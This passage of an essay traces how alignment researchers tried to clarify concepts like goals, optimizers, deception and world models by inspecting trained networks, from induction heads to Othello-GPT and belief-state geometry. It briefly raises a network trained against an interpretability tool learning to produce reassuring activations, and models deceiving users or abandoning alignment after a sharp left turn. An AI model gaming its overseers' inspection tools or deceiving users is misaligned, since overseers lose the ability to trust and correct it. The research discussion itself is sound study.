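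The concept of "copying" changed more, because the networks contained cases that nobody had considered when the word seemed clear. Elhage and colleagues wanted an automatic test for heads that copy, but had trouble saying what it should detect. In slightly larger models, some heads passed on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helped the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. These heads seemed to be copying something, though not any particular word. The researchers tried several mathematical definitions and settled on one that they admitted was imperfect.

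In-context learning also mattered to alignment theorists because it was an obvious place to look for a mesa-optimizer. A model that learns something new while it reads might be running an optimization process of its own. Olsson and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers", though they had not run a separate test for mesa-optimization. They found that induction heads were the main mechanism for in-context learning, at least in small models.

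Even this simple circuit raises a problem for the 2019 definition of an optimizer. An induction head scores every earlier position and draws mostly on the one that scores highest. Hardly anyone would call that optimization in the sense that worried Hubinger and his co-authors. But their definition, which relies on search and an explicit objective, does not clearly exclude it, because they did not say what makes a score an objective. Once researchers know exactly what a circuit does, they can see that the remaining question is how to define an optimizer.

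### What Olah asked for

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Dewey had worked, invited proposals for alignment research in October 2021. Olah wrote the part on interpretability, which the programme's organizers, Bergal and Beckstead (2021), published as *Interpretability*. Its main aim was to let auditors read networks as people read code, so that they could find safety problems nobody had thought to test for. Olah estimated that researchers understood about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and a much smaller share of any other network.

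Two of the call's suggested questions involved unclear concepts. One was what happens inside a model during in-context learning, and the call named mesa-optimization as a possibility that would matter for safety. The other was whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users. Olah wrote that formalizing this would be "part of the challenge" and offered two versions. In the weaker one, the model represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the stronger one, it also represents another person in the conversation and aims to make that person believe the falsehood. A model writing lines for a liar in a play could meet only the weaker version.

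The call also required methods that could discover unexpected algorithms, and ruled out methods that assume in advance what a network computes. This departs from Hubinger's 2019 plan, which assumed a separate world model, search and objective. A researcher following Olah's rule might find that a network has none of these parts. But Olah did not present the rule as a way to improve the concepts, and most of the call is about reading larger networks more completely.

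Paul Christiano welcomed the call in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021). He advised researchers to understand small pieces of networks deeply before worrying about scale, because the work was still "at an extremely preliminary stage". In a comment on the version that Bergal and Beckstead posted, he wrote that interpretability could provide compelling warnings of future risks and was also "reasonably likely to be helpful in unpredictable ways". He did not mention clearer concepts, though they might be among those benefits.

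### Nineteen reasons for interpretability

In 2022 Neel Nanda, who worked on both transformer papers, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of the reasons he had heard for doing interpretability research. He took several from Hubinger's essay on Olah's views. He also asked a small discussion group to rate the reasons, but warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

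| No. | How interpretability might help | Group's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It shows why a model gives misaligned answers, which speeds up other alignment research | 1 |
| 2 | It reveals principles that help people predict future systems | 7 |
| 3 | Developers can audit a model before releasing it | 3 |
| 4 | They can look for deception, which is easier than a full audit | 2 |
| 5 | Rival developers can check and trust one another's systems | 19 |
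| 6 | It gives evidence for or against the threats that theorists describe | 4 |
| 7 | People can train models to do the right thing for the right reasons | 8 |
| 8 | Overseers can check each stage when they use one system to help train the next | 5 |
| 9 | Developers can use an interpretability tool as part of the loss | 13 |
| 10 | People may come to expect companies to inspect models before releasing them | 12 |
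| 11 | Regulators can write better rules | 18 |
| 12 | Machine-learning researchers learn to foresee failures | 14 |
| 13 | They notice how little they understand now | 16 |
| 14 | Understanding an opaque system can hardly fail to help | 15 |
| 15 | People can use what a model has learned without deploying an agent | 17 |
| 16 | Aligned AI systems can use the tools to interpret stronger ones | 9 |
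| 17 | People can predict sudden changes in ability or alignment | 11 |
| 18 | Developers can catch misalignment early in training | 6 |
| 19 | It helps people get at what a model knows | 10 |

The list does not name deconfusion. The closest reasons are the sixth and the second, for which Nanda's example was the sudden appearance of induction heads, but both produce something other than clearer concepts. The sixth involves looking for inner misalignment in a network to learn whether it happens, which requires already having some idea of what would count. The search might show that this idea is unclear, but Nanda did not list that as a benefit. The fourteenth reason would include clearer concepts, along with anything else people might learn.

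Beth Barnes published another list in April 2022. It summarized an idea Collin Burns was working on, which was to look for a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to truthfulness. Finding one would give researchers a way to measure something people already had a word for. The search could also make the word more precise if researchers found several candidate directions and had to decide which one they meant.

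### Murphy uses the word

Evan Murphy made the connection between interpretability and deconfusion explicit in May 2022, in a post written as the final project for a course on AI safety. The post described seven ways interpretability might succeed well enough to help solve alignment. The most ambitious was being able to fully understand any network, and others included reliable lie detection and finding out what a system believes about whether it is in training. Under a heading that mentions deconfusion, Murphy also discussed benefits that nobody could foresee, and wrote that researchers understood very little about "what it even means for an AI to 'know' something or have 'goals'". Murphy thought that looking inside networks would certainly help clarify these concepts, which could open up new approaches.

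Murphy added that studying today's networks might be much less useful if developers built advanced AI by some method very different from deep learning. MIRI had partly avoided this problem by working on concepts that did not depend on a particular AI design.

The passage on deconfusion is only a few paragraphs long, but the rest of the post depends on it more than Murphy acknowledged. In the second scenario, researchers can reliably detect mesa-optimizers and identify their exact goals. That requires knowing what a goal is, which Murphy later said nobody understands well. Murphy also repeated Hubinger's proposal to find the world model using mutual information, and the difficulties with that proposal apply to Murphy's post too.

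### Nanda on agents trained by reward

Nanda came closer to the same idea in a series of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, begun in December 2022. The ninth part, *200 COP in MI* (2023), concerns reinforcement learning, which means training systems to act in ways that earn reward. Nanda wrote that people had "deep confusions" about how these systems work and that studying their internals could teach researchers a lot. He asked whether such a system models its environment or is just a large collection of learned rules, whether it represents a goal, and whether it plans. He complained that much alignment work on these systems was speculative or drew conclusions only from behaviour, and he wanted it based on what happens inside them.

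One of Nanda's suggested projects shows how this could work. Researchers had trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well but went to the end of the level instead. People often describe this as pursuing the wrong goal. Nanda proposed finding out what the network was doing. It might represent the end of the level as something to reach, or it might only tend to move right, and the word "goal" fits the first case much better. Nanda warned that his expertise was in language models and that he expected these systems to be harder to understand.

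### Wentworth's convergence claim

By December 2022, Wentworth thought that theorists and interpretability researchers were starting to converge. In a progress report on his plan, he wrote that by early that year he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem, which was how to identify the abstractions a system uses and match them with those people use. Interpretability researchers seemed to him to be approaching it from the experimental side. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the alignment field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks, with theorists working out what kinds of mathematical structure to look for.

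Wentworth had little evidence for convergence. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's papers he meant, he replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the subject yet. He also conceded that many interpretability researchers had not accepted his description of their work. In his view, they had to match structures inside a network with structures in the world, and it was nearly useless to label part of a network with an English phrase that had no clear mathematics behind it. So he was partly predicting that they would come to agree with him. Interpretability grew quickly in the next two years, but it remained one kind of alignment research among several, so the outcome he gave a 40% chance probably did not happen.

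Wentworth's own attempts at measurement had gone badly, apart from an early success with an image generator. He and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, but this "basically did not work". One reader warned that faster progress than expected in theory and slower progress in practice might mean the theory was becoming detached from reality, a risk Wentworth had flagged himself.

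For deconfusion, the most important part of the post is that Wentworth changed his mind about "corrigibility", roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. He had doubted that it was a coherent concept, since MIRI's attempts to formalize it had run into trouble, but he now thought it might be one. He wrote that it was "an empirical question" whether a network could naturally express corrigibility, human values or some other target in its own internal language. If so, argument alone could not settle which of these concepts to use, and someone would have to look inside networks to find out.

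### The argument in premises

None of these people set out the whole argument, but one can put it together from what they wrote:

1. Alignment researchers rely on concepts that are too unclear to reason with safely. Soares supplied this premise in 2018 for "optimization" and Wentworth in 2021 for agency. Murphy applied it to knowing and having goals.
2. Trained networks are examples, or at least early relatives, of the systems that these concepts are supposed to describe. Wentworth put networks on his list of real systems to study, alongside bacteria and markets. Murphy accepted the premise on the condition that advanced AI resembles today's deep learning.
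3. People can find out what algorithms a trained network runs. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues showed this for parts of small language models. For large ones, Olah's call stated it as an aim.
4. Knowing those algorithms can show that a concept is unclear or badly chosen, and suggest a better one. Wentworth came closest to saying this when he called the choice of alignment target an empirical question. Nanda's questions about agents trained by reward assume something similar.
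5. Therefore, people can clarify the concepts of alignment by looking inside trained networks. Murphy drew this conclusion and called it deconfusion.

The fourth premise had the least support in 2022. The trouble with "copying" is a real example, but the researchers had needed that term for their own work, and nobody's case for AI risk depended on it. The induction-head papers contain no comparable discovery about goals or world models. It was also unclear whether anyone could recognize a goal in a network without first defining "goal", and researchers soon disagreed about this.

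### Who and what moved

Few people moved between agent foundations and interpretability. Wentworth, Christiano and Garrabrant were still doing mainly theoretical work in 2022, and Olah's colleagues had not come from agent foundations. There were personal links, since Hubinger had written up Olah's views and Nanda had once interned with Filan. The word "deconfusion" was hardly used in interpretability. Murphy used it, but as a newcomer summarizing the field for a course, and it does not appear in Olah's call or Nanda's list.

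The aim of deconfusion spread further than the word, although interpretability researchers treated it as secondary. In a February 2023 episode of AXRP, Filan asked Nanda whether he studied networks to judge whether a particular model was safe or to improve people's general understanding of deep learning. Nanda expected that understanding what happens inside networks would make many confusions easier to resolve, including those in alignment, but he found judging the safety of particular models "somewhat more compelling". He wasn't sure that a better general science of deep learning would reduce the risk from AI, and thought it might increase it. He mentioned a recent paper on a new network design meant to compete with the transformer, which had compared its design with induction heads and might have taken inspiration from them. Soares had kept MIRI's results private because he feared a similar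 effect.

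## 2022 to 2023: does the concept or the measurement come first?

Arun Jose, an alignment researcher, tried to find the objective inside a network trained by reward. In January 2023 he admitted that he had not worked out beforehand what he was looking for. This is the most obvious difficulty with clarifying concepts by looking inside networks. To find a goal or an optimizer in a network, a researcher has to know what would count as one, and a researcher who knows that seems to have clarified the concept already. Critics also doubted that such findings would matter for advanced AI, that interpretability was an efficient way to get them, and that "agency" referred to anything precise.

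### Looking for an objective without defining one

Jose trained a network on one reward until it presumably understood its environment, then trained it on an unrelated reward. He reasoned that the second round would mostly change the network's objective, since the network already knew the environment. To test this, he applied the opposite change. If the second round had raised a weight from 0.4 to 0.7, he would lower it from 0.4 to 0.1. The altered network should then avoid whatever earned the second reward. He retrained it briefly on the first reward to repair the general damage, but it showed no visible tendency to avoid the second.

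Jose came to doubt his assumptions that reversing a change in the weights would reverse its effect and that the network worked out its actions from knowledge and a separate objective. If the network stored its responses more directly, the second round would have changed those too.

Weeks later he added a section on what an objective is. He had imagined an objective as something that a mesa-optimizer consults while it plans. But a network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, or it might be a collection of rules that different situations trigger, with no objective at all. He had chosen to look for objectives rather than agency because he thought this would need less deconfusion, but he had then acted as if it needed none.

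A better definition would have led to a better experiment, which supports the objection. But Jose noticed some of his hidden assumptions only because the experiment failed, and he thought the work had clarified his ideas about how optimizers represent objectives.

Wentworth describes a similar experience in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He began with a simple definition of a world model, in which one hidden cause explains several otherwise independent clues. Then he searched for such a model in the equations biologists use to describe how *E. coli* swims towards food. The calculation was extremely unstable, which he traced to the definition being too loose to single out one model. He concluded that the definition left out something people rely on when they treat a real system as an agent. One candidate was the requirement that the variables in a world model correspond to things in the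 agent's surroundings.

### Choosing the units

Wentworth's own version of the circularity objection is about the units that researchers have treated as representing concepts, such as neurons, directions in the activations, or simple components of weight matrices. Researchers have used these partly because they are easy to measure. They tend to be "polysemantic", meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things, and Wentworth takes this as a sign that people have chosen the units instead of discovering them. He also wants to express the human concept on the other side of the translation mathematically, because people can rarely build reliable technology on a description in ordinary language.

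Wentworth's example of a good mathematical concept is mutual information. An engineer who wants to make sure that a device's radio noise reveals nothing about a secret signal might check that the two have zero correlation. But if the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is its square, the correlation is zero even though an eavesdropper can tell whether the signal was 0. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so testing for it would detect the leak. If it were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything about the signal from the noise, however clever the method. Wentworth wants concepts of agency that are this robust.

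One LessWrong commenter proposed a way to measure goals using Flint's idea of retargetability. A network's goal would be the smallest set of weights one must change to make the network pursue something else equally well. The smaller that set was as a share of the network's weights, the more of an optimizer the network would be. A reply pointed out that this assumes individual weights are the right units to count. One can change all million entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix by adding a pattern that takes only 2,000 numbers to specify, and counting weights would make this simple change look large.

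Researchers can also choose the units first and train a network to fit them. In an exchange in *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a researcher who had worked on such a method disputed an estimate that it cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary training. The researcher added that even a model 100 times behind the frontier would be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. This value depends on whether a network built to be simple works the same way as ordinary ones.

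In 2021 Wentworth hoped that his "thermometer of abstraction" would help test theory. By 2023 he expected the instrument to follow from a theorem, still unproved, about which structures in a trained system correspond to abstractions in its environment. He argued that experiments can show that a researcher has chosen the wrong concepts but do not supply better ones.

### Would a better brain scanner help?

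Thomas Kwa reached almost the opposite conclusion after a year at MIRI. In September 2022 he joined a small team that Soares mentored, and he discusses its work in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). He says Soares's method of deconfusion starts with two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. For example, theorems show that nobody can deduce a person's preferences from behaviour alone, yet people often guess them well after watching someone for a while. Kwa had heard that researchers at another institute began from this conflict and soon moved on to ordinary computer science and experiments, but his own team never reached that stage.

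Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, was more positive. He had wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. A colleague noticed that the agent in this model could not plan to gather evidence. The fix required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led the team back to problems that had motivated logical induction. Gillen said the exercise taught him a lot but produced no insights new to others.

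Kwa doubted that early-stage deconfusion deserved much more investment, even in interpretability. Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would do more for their field than a theoretical breakthrough. Interpretability researchers could already measure every neuron, he wrote, and were "just missing the software". He also repeated a comparison from the interpretability researcher David Bau. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out by reasoning that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form but got no further, whereas Crick, Franklin and Watson used X-ray data to discover the structure of DNA.

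A commenter, aysja, who had studied neuroscience, disagreed. Neuroscientists had collected ever finer data for a century but still understood very little, because they needed theory to decide which facts to collect. When aysja wanted to know whether the human cortex runs the same algorithm throughout, the huge literature on its structure was almost no help, because nobody knew how the structure related to the computation. The DNA story also left out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal". It had to be stable, like a crystal, but could not simply repeat, because a repeating pattern carries little information. Crick and Watson both said his ideas had guided their search.

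Kwa accepted much of this. He replied that theory seems to matter most early in a field and experiments later, but that AI does not fit the pattern. Its basic concepts are unclear, which suggests an early stage, yet its engineers make rapid progress without clarifying them. He still thought alignment would need theory.

Aysja had the stronger argument about scanning. Interpretability researchers had perfect access to their networks in 2021, yet Olah estimated that they understood only a minority of the neurons in even one image classifier. Writing the missing "software" that Kwa mentioned would require deciding what to calculate from those measurements, which is largely a conceptual problem.

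### How people measured temperature before they understood it

People once faced the same circular problem when measuring temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to know the temperature, which required a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they solved the problem.

The people who first measured temperature started with touch. Their first instruments had no numbers and showed only that something had become hotter or colder. These usually agreed with touch but were more consistent, so people began to trust the instrument when the two disagreed. For instance, lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in ice water. The instruments also helped people find events that always seemed to happen at the same reading, such as ice melting and water boiling, and they used these to mark a scale. Better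 thermometers then showed that the temperature of boiling water varied more than it had seemed to. Water with little dissolved air can get well above 100 degrees Celsius before it boils, so experimenters used the temperature of the steam above the water instead.

Scales based on different liquids also disagreed. A water thermometer marked at the same two points as a mercury one reads only about 26 when the mercury one reads 50. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found that he could choose between liquids and gases without a theory of heat by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass, while air thermometers agreed more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, and he and James Joule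 used experiments on gases to work out how far off the air thermometer was.

Nobody had a correct concept before measuring, or a reliable instrument before thinking about what it measured. Jose's failed experiment and Wentworth's search in *E. coli* look like early steps of the same kind, so the circularity objection doesn't show that the method must fail.

The comparison with temperature may not hold, however. Most people agree about which of two pans is hotter, but they disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity that objects in contact come to share, and there may be no such quantity for goals. Finally, a network trained against an interpretability tool might learn to produce reassuring activations, whereas relying on a thermometer does not change how its mercury behaves.

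Researchers could adapt Regnault's test by applying several independent methods for locating goals to the same networks, including some built to have a known goal against which the methods could be checked. If the methods agreed, and their results predicted what the networks did in new situations, the lack of a perfect definition at the start would matter much less. Persistent disagreement would suggest that "goal" covers several different properties.

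### Soares and the hard part

In July 2022 Soares argued that many plans for alignment, including interpretability, miss the hard part. He called this the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new situations while its alignment does not. Kwa, who came to find the idea natural but thought it less than 80% likely to be basically true, explained that alignment is harder if a system becomes general, becomes dangerous and breaks its developers' safety assumptions all at once.

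If Soares is right, what people learn from today's networks may not apply to the systems that worry them most. Kwa noted that a system that can reflect on its own thinking might rewrite its concepts in a more efficient form, or adopt a new moral philosophy that changes its priorities. If an auditor had identified the system's goal before such a change, that finding would be out of date.

Soares did not object to people studying networks. Kwa had asked how he could learn the skills Soares was teaching by examining the weights of a small language model, and Soares recalled thinking "boy wouldn't that be nice". He encouraged Kwa to try such a project if he felt he could learn from it. But he said he saw no way to solve alignment with such experiments, and that he would have been doing them himself if he had.

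His argument is a stronger objection to using interpretability as a safeguard than to using it as a source of concepts. An audit has to be right about the system a company is about to release, but a concept can still be useful after the network that prompted it is obsolete. Kwa thought that experiments might one day show what form reflection takes in AI systems, and that people could then make safer assumptions about it.

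Researchers can gather evidence on part of this dispute by checking whether concepts that work for weaker models still describe stronger ones, and whether alignment carries over to new situations less well than ability does. But Soares's prediction concerns systems more capable than any that have been tested, so reassuring results from weaker ones can't refute it.

### Is interpretability the best way to get there?

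Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) was the longest attack on interpretability. He went through Nanda's list of reasons for the research and rejected most of them. More generally, he argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For instance, researchers could detect the sudden improvement in copying by testing models during training, and induction heads only explained it afterwards.

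He was equally doubtful that interpretability would produce clearer concepts. He thought conceptual advances were more urgent than interpretability, but that people would make them faster by thinking directly about a problem such as deception. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything about deception from interpretability. The field had not even defined its central concept, the feature. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that responds to pictures of guns. Finding this feature does not show whether the system is dangerous or just good at recognizing dangerous objects.

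Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since Galileo could not have listed the practical uses of astronomy. Ngo called interpretability "our clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Another commenter explicitly defended deconfusion, arguing that detailed observation is especially useful when all the existing hypotheses are subtly wrong, because an experiment designed to choose between them can't show that they are all wrong.

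Others thought working on theory directly would be more efficient. One commenter recommended the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that describes how very wide networks learn. If it explained 80% of a model's behaviour, interpretability researchers could focus on the other 20%. Ngo answered that such theories cover little of how networks relate to the real world, which any general theory of deep learning would have to explain. The commenter conceded that the kernel leaves out how networks learn features, but still wanted it as a baseline.

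In a 2023 reply, Rohin Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability research, but not as a way to clarify concepts. He hoped it would give alignment researchers new tools, such as a way to check claims about what a model is internally considering. He also liked the idea of understanding deep learning in a principled way, but wrote that he would not have chosen basic interpretability research for that purpose. He favoured practical tasks because researchers who have misunderstood a network will fail at them.

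Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, read Segerie's post while considering doing more interpretability work and was mostly not dissuaded. He said that much of Segerie's case rested on existing work being unimpressive, and that people could do better work. Charlie Steiner described a case where looking inside a model might be necessary, in which developers want to use the model's knowledge of human preferences. Several parts of the network might predict people's choices equally well on a small test, one by representing human psychology and another by treating some outcomes as simply better. These parts could make different predictions in new situations, so the developers would have to decide which one they meant by "a model of human preferences".

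Ryan Greenblatt proposed a measurable standard for success. Researchers should be able to pick parts of a model at random and explain almost any of them well enough to account for 90% of the optimization that training put into it. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the explanations should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion weights, he expected the explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. In 2023 researchers were far from meeting this standard. The work on neurons that detect curves in images had explained about half of the loss, which Greenblatt thought was probably well under 10% of the optimization, because each improvement in a model takes far more compute than the last.

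Greenblatt's standard could show whether people understand a network, but a complete explanation might still leave "deception" as unclear as before. Settling the argument about efficiency would require comparing which unclear concepts each approach had clarified and how much effort that took. In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that scientific understanding had "genuine value that I was dismissing". His example was that interpretability had helped him dissolve the problem of consciousness, a claim other people can hardly check. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat simpler methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

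### Perhaps there is no precise concept to find

All these arguments assume that a better concept of agency exists. In the discussion under *The Plan − 2023 Version*, one commenter explained why it might not. Pressure is a precise concept because only a few things can raise the pressure in a box, such as heating the gas or adding more of it. Good grades are a poor measure of ability because students can get them by being intelligent, by memorizing or by cheating. The commenter wrote that if "agency" and "goal" summarize billions of small, partly independent causes that each system acquired through its own history, there seems to be little hope of making them as precise as pressure.

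Wentworth had already answered part of this by arguing that a system with an enormous number of tiny causes can still have a simple summary. A gas is one example, because its energy is a good enough summary for predicting its distant future. Biologists likewise find far more orderly structure in cells than random mutation would suggest. The comparison with a gas is limited, though, because its molecules are largely interchangeable and the parts of a trained network are not.

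He also argued that a concept can be approximate and still be safe to use, provided that the error is small everywhere. Let *U*(*x*) be how good an outcome *x* really is and *P*(*x*) a measure that is never wrong by more than ε. If *x* scores best on the measure and *y* is really best, then

*U*(*x*) ≥ *P*(*x*) − ε ≥ *P*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε

If a measure is always within 1 point of the true value, the option that scores highest on it is at most 2 points worse than the best option. But a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it produced could make huge numbers of useless tiny ones, because for nails that small, the count was not even a rough measure of useful output. A loose concept of "goal" might fail in the same way in unusual situations, which are the ones that matter most for alignment.

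The commenter who raised the problem did not think it was fatal either. Living things have to control themselves, the commenter argued, and a brain that had to manage every cause separately could hardly move a hand. Organisms therefore need parts that they can direct in simple ways, and people should be able to understand those parts. One reply pointed out that a body may not be organized around what people want to control, such as obesity in a modern environment. Another compared the fins of fish with the flippers of dolphins. Both steer the animal, but muscles inside the fish's body move its fins, while a flipper has the finger bones of a land animal's foreleg. Different networks might similarly produce goal-directed behaviour through different internal structures. "Goal" would then have a clear meaning for behaviour, but no single internal structure would correspond to it across networks.

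To produce strong evidence against the view that agency is only a loose summary, researchers would need to find a small number of quantities inside independently trained networks that predict what each network pursues, even in situations designed to make the prediction fail. Failure to find them would be harder to interpret, because Wentworth's explanation for an apparently hopeless tangle is that people have picked the wrong units, and he can say this however many attempts fail.

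## 2022 to 2026: what looking inside did to the concept of a world model

Researchers have tested the concept of a "world model" inside trained networks more fully than any other unclear concept that Soares discussed in 2018. This is partly because they can choose a small world, such as a board game, whose true state they know at every moment, and check what they find in the network against that state.

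### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a person therefore has to keep track of the whole board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it no rules and no board. Each of the 60 squares a player can choose was represented by an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the second version's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained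 network. Memory alone could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer. On the random network it was wrong on 26%.

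*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern about this result that a flexible probe may be working out the state of the board on its own. The comparison with a random network partly addresses this, because the same kind of probe could not work out the board from that network's activations. But the trained network might have supplied only useful information that the probe then combined to work out the board.

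The interventions were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The impossible boards are the better test, because they cannot have appeared in the network's training.

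### Mine and yours

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn. When Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

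A little arithmetic shows how a change of labels can matter so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*, and a linear probe has to detect black discs with the score

score = *a* × *m* + *b* × *t* + *c*

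The score must be positive when *m* and *t* are both 1 and when both are −1. Adding those two scores gives 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The score must be negative when *m* and *t* differ, and adding the scores for those two cases also gives 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. Since *c* can't be both, no linear probe can separate the matching cases from the differing ones, however much data it has. A small neural network can, and on this account the 2022 probe had been converting the probed network's categories into the researchers' own.

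The new labels also made the network easier to control. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about as good as the older, more complicated method. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network itself uses this division.

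The experimenters had used the wrong categories for this network. "Black" and "white" describe the board correctly and are the obvious labels for somebody watching a game, but they made a simple representation look complicated. A failed probe for some other property, such as a goal, could mislead people in the same way. Correcting the categories was easier here than it would be for a goal, because everybody already agreed on what an Othello board was and the better labels were a simple rearrangement of the old ones.

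The finding has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found board features in seven language models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied a stricter baseline, the accuracy of predicting the board from the moves while ignoring colour changes. With the relative labels, a linear probe on Othello-GPT closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Even simpler categories may exist. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes for each square ignore that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

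Nanda and colleagues also found that the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. When few empty squares remain, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Whether a network uses a world model can therefore be a matter of degree.

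### Beliefs instead of pictures

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, but evidence usually leaves some doubt about the state of the world. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, worked out what a network should represent in such cases. (The residual stream is the running list of activations that each layer of a transformer adds to.)

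Suppose a distant factory is either running or idle, and every hour a sensor reports which, correctly 80% of the time. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the factory is running sees the report "running". By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Before the next report, the factory may have changed. If it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, the chance that it is running an hour later is

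0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second report of "running" would raise this to 0.92, and a report of "idle" would lower it to 0.42. The observer's probabilities at any moment are called a belief state. For a process with any number of hidden states, Shai and colleagues write the belief state as a list η and combine both steps in one rule:

new η = η*T* / (sum of the entries of η*T*)

Each possible token has its own table *T*. Each entry gives the probability that the process, starting from one state, emits that token and moves to another.

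Shai and colleagues expected a network trained to predict tokens to represent belief states. They based this expectation on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists first developed for chaotic systems. According to the theory, a perfect predictor must distinguish two histories if they imply different futures, even when they imply the same next token.

The theory also predicts the shape that the belief states should form. In the factory example, the probabilities for the coming hour stay between 0.13 and 0.87. After a report of "running" they lie between 0.40 and 0.87, and after "idle" between 0.13 and 0.60. Each report maps the whole range onto a smaller copy, and the next report shrinks the copies in the same way. Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens, so a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty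 about one hidden state. Each token maps the set of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of that set. Repeating this indefinitely produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

They trained a transformer on this process and recorded its activations, each a list of 64 numbers. Then they used linear regression to find the plane in the activation space that best matched the correct belief states. The activations projected onto this plane formed the predicted fractal. The fractal developed gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

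The researchers used a second process to test whether the network represented more than its prediction of the next token. The process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor has to retain the first bit to get the third right. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The researchers found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

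This work separated two things that people had called a world model: a model of how the world works and an estimate of its current state. Othello is a special case in which the estimate is certain. The work is also a good example of combining theory with inspection, since nobody would have looked for that fractal without the theory.

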